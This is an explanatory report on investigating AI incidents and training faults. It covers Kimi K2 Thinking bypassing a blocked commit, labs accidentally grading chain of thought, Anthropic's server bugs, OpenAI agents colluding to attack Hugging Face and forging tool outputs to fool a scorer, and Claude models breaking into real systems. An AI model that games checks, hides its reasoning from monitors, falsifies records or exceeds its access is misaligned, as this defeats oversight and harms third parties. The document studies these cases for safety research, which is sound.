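Ethical concern had the largest effect, about three times that of any other motive, although it was not the reason the model gave most often. The model warned a board much more readily than a regulator, which ethical concern alone does not obviously explain. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

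They also found that one cause can mask another. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original scenario, but it lowered the rate once they had removed several stronger motives. An investigator who tested each feature separately would have missed the country's effect.

### The blocked commit

Changing one feature shows what influenced an act. Investigators decide between rival explanations of the act by testing each one's predictions in new experiments. The best worked example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, and appears in both the essay and the underlying paper, *Model Incrimination*.

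The user asked the model to make a small improvement to a software library by setting up an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data), adding a marker file and committing the result. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, the model often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes claimed that its own approach was better than the user's.

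The researchers tested three explanations:

- *The model was avoiding effort.* If so, it should go around the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as they reduced the number of errors.
- *It mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone.* If so, it should sometimes recommend leaving them when asked about the situation as an outside adviser. It never did.
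- *It knew that the user would object and went ahead anyway.* If so, it should try to hide what it had done. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, where a narrow review would miss the workaround. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors.

They concluded that the model really was inclined to avoid effort, and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first conclusion is much firmer because it rests on a prediction that came true. The second rests on not finding concealment, which could have other explanations. The model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice of review. It may also have been willing to cut corners but not to hide that it had, even if it knew the user would object.

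Asking the model directly would not have settled the question. In another of these scenarios, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. According to the same LessWrong comment, it called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked it in the same run to explain its own conduct, but never when they described the conduct as someone else's.

A third experiment with this model shows how easily a change can affect more than the investigator intended. The model had to improve another model's mathematical ability by rewriting its prompt, but it often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They attributed the copying to poor judgement. But the instruction may also have signalled that someone was watching for copying, and a model that had been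 cheating deliberately might have stopped for that reason.

Researchers could measure how reliable these methods are by testing them on cases with a known answer. The essay suggests giving an investigator two models that perform the same bad act, one on purpose and one by mistake, to tell apart. In a version its researchers tried, an agent has to repay a friend whose address is one letter different from another address. One model is secretly instructed to send the money to the wrong address, while the other makes the payment without any such instruction and the researchers then edit its history so that the wrong address appears throughout.

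### What outside investigators need

The company that made the model has the best access to the evidence and a strong interest in the outcome. On 28 July 2026 METR published proposals for investigations by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks they would need:

- They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. This covers all the experiments described above.
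- They need complete transcripts, or the original environments, to reconstruct what happened.
- They should be able to interview staff, who may know about decisions that no log contains.
- They should be able to search the training data with a language model that follows their instructions, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.
- For the deepest investigations, it would help to remove parts of the training data, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappears.

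The last two would connect a single incident to its origin in training. METR wants to know, for instance, whether a particular reinforcement-learning run rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. Retraining a frontier model from random weights to find out would take too much time and money to be realistic. An investigator could more plausibly repeat one late stage of training from a checkpoint, if the developer had kept the checkpoint, the data and the graders.

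METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner. Access on this scale also exposes trade secrets. To protect them, Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised work on the developer's premises or specially built interfaces to the model.

### Where re-running fails

The warning-shot essay names the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for re-running an incident. These are not enough if the agent used live services. A website may have changed since, and investigators can't ask a bank or another company to let the agent repeat its actions. The essay suggests having a language model imitate the missing services, but if the imitation is unconvincing, the agent could suspect a test and act differently. Small numerical differences between machines matter less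 here than in proofs of training, because the investigator compares rates over many runs and does not need an identical replay.

Estimating those rates takes many runs. If an act occurs in 13% of runs and a change lowers this to 10%, an investigator needs well over a thousand runs of each version to detect the difference reliably. This is expensive when each run lasts several hours. The work also takes so much human effort that investigators could not keep up with a monitoring system that raised many false alarms.

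The experiments with the investor email showed that several motives can fit one act, and a model may not have motives in the human sense at all. The essay credits Jack Lindsey of Anthropic with the point that one part of a model might drive an act while another part represents it as wrong. Its researchers try to avoid this problem by using "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. By that definition, Kimi K2 Thinking's avoidance of effort counts as a motivation, whatever is happening inside the model.

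The method also depends on readable reasoning. The essay argues that investigators need more than the monitor some developers hope will be enough, one that reliably answers yes-or-no questions about an agent, because they would have to know what to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken its search results for a prompt injection. Written reasoning can already mislead, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments at OpenAI in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating instead. Training models this way may make their transcripts look better while removing the evidence that an investigator would need.

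## Training and serving faults that labs found afterwards

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid scoring a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. In 2026 both disclosed that they had accidentally scored it while training several released models. These faults were in the developers' own code, unlike incidents in which an agent does something harmful. The disclosures, along with company reports on faulty updates and servers, give outsiders a rare view of how well developers audit their own work.

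### What happens when a grader sees the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour that the answers may conceal. In one training run on programming tasks, OpenAI had a monitor read the agent's reasoning and actions. The agent discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the training environments (tasks with their tools and graders). The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests.

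A grader should normally receive only the answer and the actions, not the reasoning. Suppose a model has to repair a program. An honest attempt would fail and score 2, but cheating by copying the expected test results into the program would score 10. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, the model scores 10 whether or not it first writes "I'll just copy the expected results". Training then rewards cheating but not hiding it, so a monitor can still find it in the reasoning. If the grader does see that sentence and lowers the score to 3, cheating without writing it still scores 10, so training favours leaving it out. This happened in the OpenAI experiments mentioned earlier, in which a penalised model hid its cheating.

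### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, assesses the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. It discloses that a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes involved office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the public had been using an affected model for about two months before the report appeared. The passage that discloses the error doesn't explain how or when staff found it.

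*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes an earlier, separate fault that exposed reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had noticed it and reported it in the model's system card, which describes the model's testing. Redwood argues that Anthropic should then have changed its process to prevent any repeat. The older Claude Opus 4 had also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether avoiding this was a priority.

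In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought. This statement describes a policy, and to confirm that a training run followed it, someone has to check what the graders received.

The problem also affected models released after the disclosure. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after the report on Mythos Preview. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Redwood's post notes that the error had affected 7.8% of that model's episodes. For Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning in roughly 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic's July risk update, published with Opus 5, does not mention any exposure.

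Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but several of its tests are relevant:

- The model solved mathematics problems equally well when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. In this area, at least, it was not using the text to carry information that people could not read.
- In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate with long reasoning rose to about 3.8%, from about 0% for earlier models.
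- It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

These results show how well the model can conceal things, but they can't isolate the effect of the error, partly because Opus 4.6 had the same fault. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a better comparison, because the figure fell from 7.8% to 0.1% between them. They had roughly equal success at secret side tasks, which suggests that the exposure had little effect on this ability. But the two models also differ in other ways, so only repeating the training without the error would settle the question.

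Commenters on Redwood's post disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. One argued that a grader for office or computer tasks checks only whether the model finished the job, so the reasoning would not affect the score. Others replied that a grader model would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic's report somewhat supports the second view, since it says that in some cases the code that received the reasoning included preference models (models trained to judge which answers people would prefer).

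Anthropic was already running other audits. Before training, it checks environments for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. These checks caught many faults, but not all. During training, a monitor checks episodes for signs of misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested a key component of this monitor on realistic examples of cheating, the component detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe problem. It did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. As Anthropic describes them, these audits examine the design of the tasks and the behaviour of the model, so both could miss a fault that sends the wrong text to the reward code.

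### OpenAI's scan of past runs

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it also praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to automatically detect accidental grading of this reasoning and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI reports that the system found the fault in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's training did not have the fault. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the fault went undetected for months and through several releases.

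Redwood's praise was mistaken but reasonable given the evidence available to it. OpenAI's models often openly described their intention to misbehave, which suggested that nobody had penalised them for doing so. The scan could find what outsiders could not because the people running it had access to the training runs. Such a scan works only if the developer has kept the graders' inputs, or the code and settings that show what they were.

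OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. It said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the main evidence:

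1. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it and had slightly different instructions.
2. OpenAI measured monitorability over the affected stages of training, using a score from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly constant.
3. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
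4. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change various properties of the text. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the grading was not enough to change the properties tested.

Repeating the training was the most direct of these tests, and Anthropic's report describes no similar test for its own error. OpenAI has also published data and code for many of its monitorability tests, so other developers can run those tests on their own models.

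Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining concern is mainly about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (recorded attempts at tasks). In a hypothetical example from Redwood, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of these, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That would be 15 trajectories in a million, although Redwood's review misprints the figure as ten times that. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

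The comparison of graders would not reveal such a small effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions differ, which would hide a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood multiplies that 1% by the 1.5% of trajectories affected and by an assumed ten trillion training tokens. The result is up to 1.5 billion tokens' worth of training pressure on the reasoning, possibly more than in nearly all published experiments on the subject. OpenAI knows the real scale of its training but treats it as a commercial secret.

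OpenAI's experiments partly answer this point, since they used more affected samples than the released models' training did. But they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A model might learn to leave out rare remarks about its goals much sooner than it learns to sound more confident. Redwood therefore asks for similar experiments on such remarks. It also asks OpenAI to publish the average difference between the scores given by graders with and without access to the reasoning, relative to the normal spread of scores.

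Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed signs of dangerous goals. If it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would usually still reveal an actual attempt to do damage. The greater loss would be evidence that the model had such goals at all. The suppression could also spread to new models, because developers train them partly on the outputs of older ones. That practice, and the side effects on reasoning of training on visible answers, may well have harmed monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

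Redwood says the evidence would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure readers. But the review did make the account more complete, because OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions in the published version.

### How many checks it takes

Redwood suggests a simple audit in which a person reads 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a share p of episodes has the fault, n random examples will include at least one faulty episode with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the faults at both companies.

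| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | about 30,000 or more |

An afternoon of reading would therefore almost certainly have exposed Anthropic's largest error, provided the reader knew that reasoning should not be there. Finding the smallest error would have required automated checks or better-chosen samples. That error was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks faults may have more influence on the finished model. If the faulty episodes made up 0.01% of the run and all fell in its last 1%, 1 in 100 episodes in that part would be faulty. Checking about 300 random episodes from that part would give a 95% chance of finding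 a faulty one.

Auditors could also sample by environment. An error in an environment's code will often affect every episode that uses it, so checking a few episodes from each environment would cover rare environments that a random sample of the whole run might miss.

Redwood also proposes an automatic test that can cover many more episodes:

1. The developer takes a random recorded episode and scores it several times to see how much the score varies by chance.
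2. A program changes the chain of thought but leaves the answer and all the actions as they were.
3. The grader scores the altered episode.
4. If the score moves by more than chance would explain, the reasoning is reaching the grader.

For example, a grader might score the original episode 7, 7 and 8 in three runs, then give it 3 after the program inserts "I will fake the result" into the reasoning. Since nothing else has changed, the inserted sentence must have lowered the score. A steady score is less conclusive, because the grader might receive the reasoning but ignore the change. To check directly whether the grader receives the reasoning, a developer could insert a unique string into it and search the grader's input for that string. One commenter on Redwood's post points out that software teams routinely run automatic tests like this before they deploy new code.

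Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. Its account of the causes, which it calls speculation, includes the suggestion that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

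### Faulty updates and prompts

The GPT-4o update mentioned earlier flattered users because of a fault in how OpenAI had combined training signals. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

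OpenAI looked for the cause among its training changes. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and said that several changes that had each seemed useful might together have caused the problem. A list of changes can narrow the search, but to measure how much each one contributed, a developer would have to train versions of the model without it.

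xAI had a simpler problem with its chatbot Grok, because the fault was in readable text. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and had got around the company's review process.

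Reading the prompt was enough to settle the first case. In the second, xAI gave the time of the change, which suggests it had a record of edits, but it did not publicly name the person responsible. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can compare versions, though they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Three server bugs at once

In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models. The models' weights had not changed, so checking their hashes or signatures would not have revealed the bugs.

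| Bug | When it began | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September, with some platforms later |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The program that picks the next token sometimes dropped the most probable one | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

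The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

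Sampling would have been less useful for finding misrouted requests than for finding the exposed reasoning, because a weak answer can look like ordinary variation, while a chain of thought in a grader's input is plainly a mistake. With 0.8% of requests affected, 100 random test questions had a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated errors. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

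Users' descriptions of the problems helped the engineers tell the bugs apart, but the engineers still had to connect the bugs with particular changes to the servers. Anthropic says it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes, and did not immediately link the surge in complaints on 29 August to that day's routine change.

The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a related problem that also hid this one. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. They confirmed the fault with a short program that reproduced it on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The engineers could not reproduce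 the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live systems. Even so, users noticed the next decline before its tests did. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, three changes to Claude Code were responsible, and a different kind of evidence explained each one:

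- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. This was deliberate, and customers' feedback persuaded the company to reverse it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.
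- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic also had its models re-review the code changes that had introduced the second fault. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic has since begun giving its automated reviewer access to more of the surrounding code.

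## Outside investigations of agent incidents in 2026

The companies in the previous section investigated their own faults and chose what to publish. After a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine the evidence on its premises.

Between 7 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and tried to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. They reached private database records and code before Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

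Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about what the agents did, how they worked together, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free API credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' original reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and the team pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. METR published the results on 26 August.

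### How the evidence grew

At first, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts. The team asked for more and had about 285 by the end of July. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the attack, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems, and the team could not tell what the search had missed.

On its second visit, in early August, the team found a way to measure how much of the relevant activity it had seen. The message board and the transcripts were separate records, so each message should also have appeared in the transcript of the agent that posted it. The team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the matching transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team found matches for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, the team had been working with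 roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every transcript from the test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board, nearly 1,200 in all. The team then traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the agent responsible, but not the exact action | 6 |
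| Found nothing | 1 |

METR concludes that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. By a standard calculation, 93 matches in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The team discovered only on its last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. It also learned that a word it had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of an agent. The team would have missed the falsification if it had published without the fuller data, which it had earlier offered to do as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI had at first preferred that option because collecting the data would take time.

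### Gaps, missing times and false entries

Most transcripts were still missing small parts, and some ended early. Restarts of the agents' computing environments had erased some recent activity, which METR estimates at 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to discover that agents were misusing an internal system. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system with a fresh copy, a sensible security measure that also erased the messages agents had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps from that period.

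Agents could also have altered the surviving messages. They had gained administrator access to the machines that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages, but it saw no attempt succeed and thinks it unlikely that they changed the record in any important way. It could not rule this out because it had no transcripts from the days when agents gained administrator access.

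The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the team looked for steps where the real time appeared, for example in the output of a command that displays the date. It then spaced the steps between those points evenly in time. If one step showed 14:00 and another 20 steps later showed 14:10, the tenth step after the first would get the time 14:05.

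The team tested this method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and METR warns that errors could reach hours where clock readings are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates were within a few minutes.

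This is accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but not always for deciding which agent did something first. One falsified entry appeared to be older than the message board. The team suspects a wrong date, a transcript in the wrong order or a false detection.

The altered transcripts mentioned earlier (at least 96, or about 7%) contained falsified tool calls. In one, a command that should have displayed "REAL" displayed "SPOOFTEST". Every case the team found was a small, obvious experiment of this kind. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The true number is probably higher, since the automated search missed several falsified calls that the team found in other ways.

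Subtler falsification is harder to exclude, because investigators could not detect a good enough forgery. METR argues that agents who had progressed to this would probably have left intermediate attempts behind, and the team saw none. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their records by editing the log files they could reach. OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits did not change what the investigators read. Separate storage did not protect against the falsified tool calls, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

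The most serious gap in the investigation was that the team could not use the model behind most of the attack. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told the team that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not resample the agents' decisions or change the circumstances to test an explanation. Based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, METR reports that they joined the attack mostly to learn about the scorer and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

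### AI analysts

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to get through all 1,300. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. Sol went through every transcript in sections, looking for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated it from 1 to 5. The team ran 12 of these searches on the full collection.
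2. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote reports.
3. The three researchers read reports and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers did not have time to read all of the results properly. They did catch a number of errors:

- One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and nobody noticed for some time.
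- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine.
- An agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change.

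The last error is the most worrying because it fits a pattern METR found, in which Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Isolated mistakes may partly cancel out in a count of 1,300 transcripts, but consistent leniency would make the agents look less deceptive overall than they were.

Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. The team did not catch it lying but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies. Another developer's model could repeat part of the analysis as a safeguard, but OpenAI would then have to give a competitor's model access to reasoning that it treats as a trade secret.

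Tracing messages to their authors gave the team a firmer check, because a person can look up the transcript and action that an analyst names as the source of a message. Tracing also let the team follow an assignment from the agent that gave it to the agent that carried it out, and it confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to a single agent. Sol also did the tracing, but OpenAI repeated the earlier check on a larger sample, which supports the method.

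METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. It also says nobody could have completed a similar investigation in six days without AI.

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the break-in, and OpenAI published reports on it. METR relied on these for some of the technical details and concentrated on the agents' behaviour. The transcripts showed why the agents broke in and how several hundred of them divided the work. A victim's server records can't show this, though they can show what an intruder reached.

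The accounts agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack to the same day, and the transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked.

OpenAI's account of the wider problem covers a longer period. At the Black Hat security conference, it said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not investigate either claim. OpenAI's full report, released on the same day as METR's, drew partly on METR's work. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

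### The dispute over scope and redaction

Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR answered that it had, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat.

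The agreement left out several other questions from METR's proposal. The team did not examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR says its scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

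OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The team's private version had more than 100, and the team paraphrased some of those left out. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the team corrected errors and also changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

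One critic praised the researchers but objected that OpenAI had got credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. The critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not agree to it.

METR acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. The researchers stand by their factual claims and conclusions. They also argue that early access has great value, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and staff while its own investigation was still under way.

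The history of the evidence supports part of this reply. OpenAI increased the collection from 80 transcripts to about 1,300 because the team kept showing what was missing, though no law required it to. But OpenAI could have refused at any stage, and the report would have been much weaker. The limits on scope are harder to defend than the redactions. METR could at least say where it had removed something important, but nobody outside OpenAI could answer the excluded questions, including how to prevent a repeat.

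### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search records of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

An AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them.

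Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each serious incident would find all four about once in 16 attempts.

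The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. On 9 September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic still had the model, so it could run tests that METR could not run at OpenAI:

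- It restarted the model partway through the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the surrounding history. They were much more likely than the original to read the results as signs of a real system.
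- It asked the model about possible harm. The model admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event, the monitor missed this incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

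In another incident, a research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic resampled the transcript, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

These results are a reason for caution about the motives in the Hugging Face case. METR had much more text to read than Anthropic did in July, but it had to rely on the same kind of evidence.

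Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents has broader terms than its work at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident periods and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the work began when Anthropic announced it, on 9 September, the eight weeks ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

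It has published other work on Anthropic, under differing terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the company's August account of the risks from its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

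In November METR released two pieces based on far greater access, both about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

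### Two investigations of one incident

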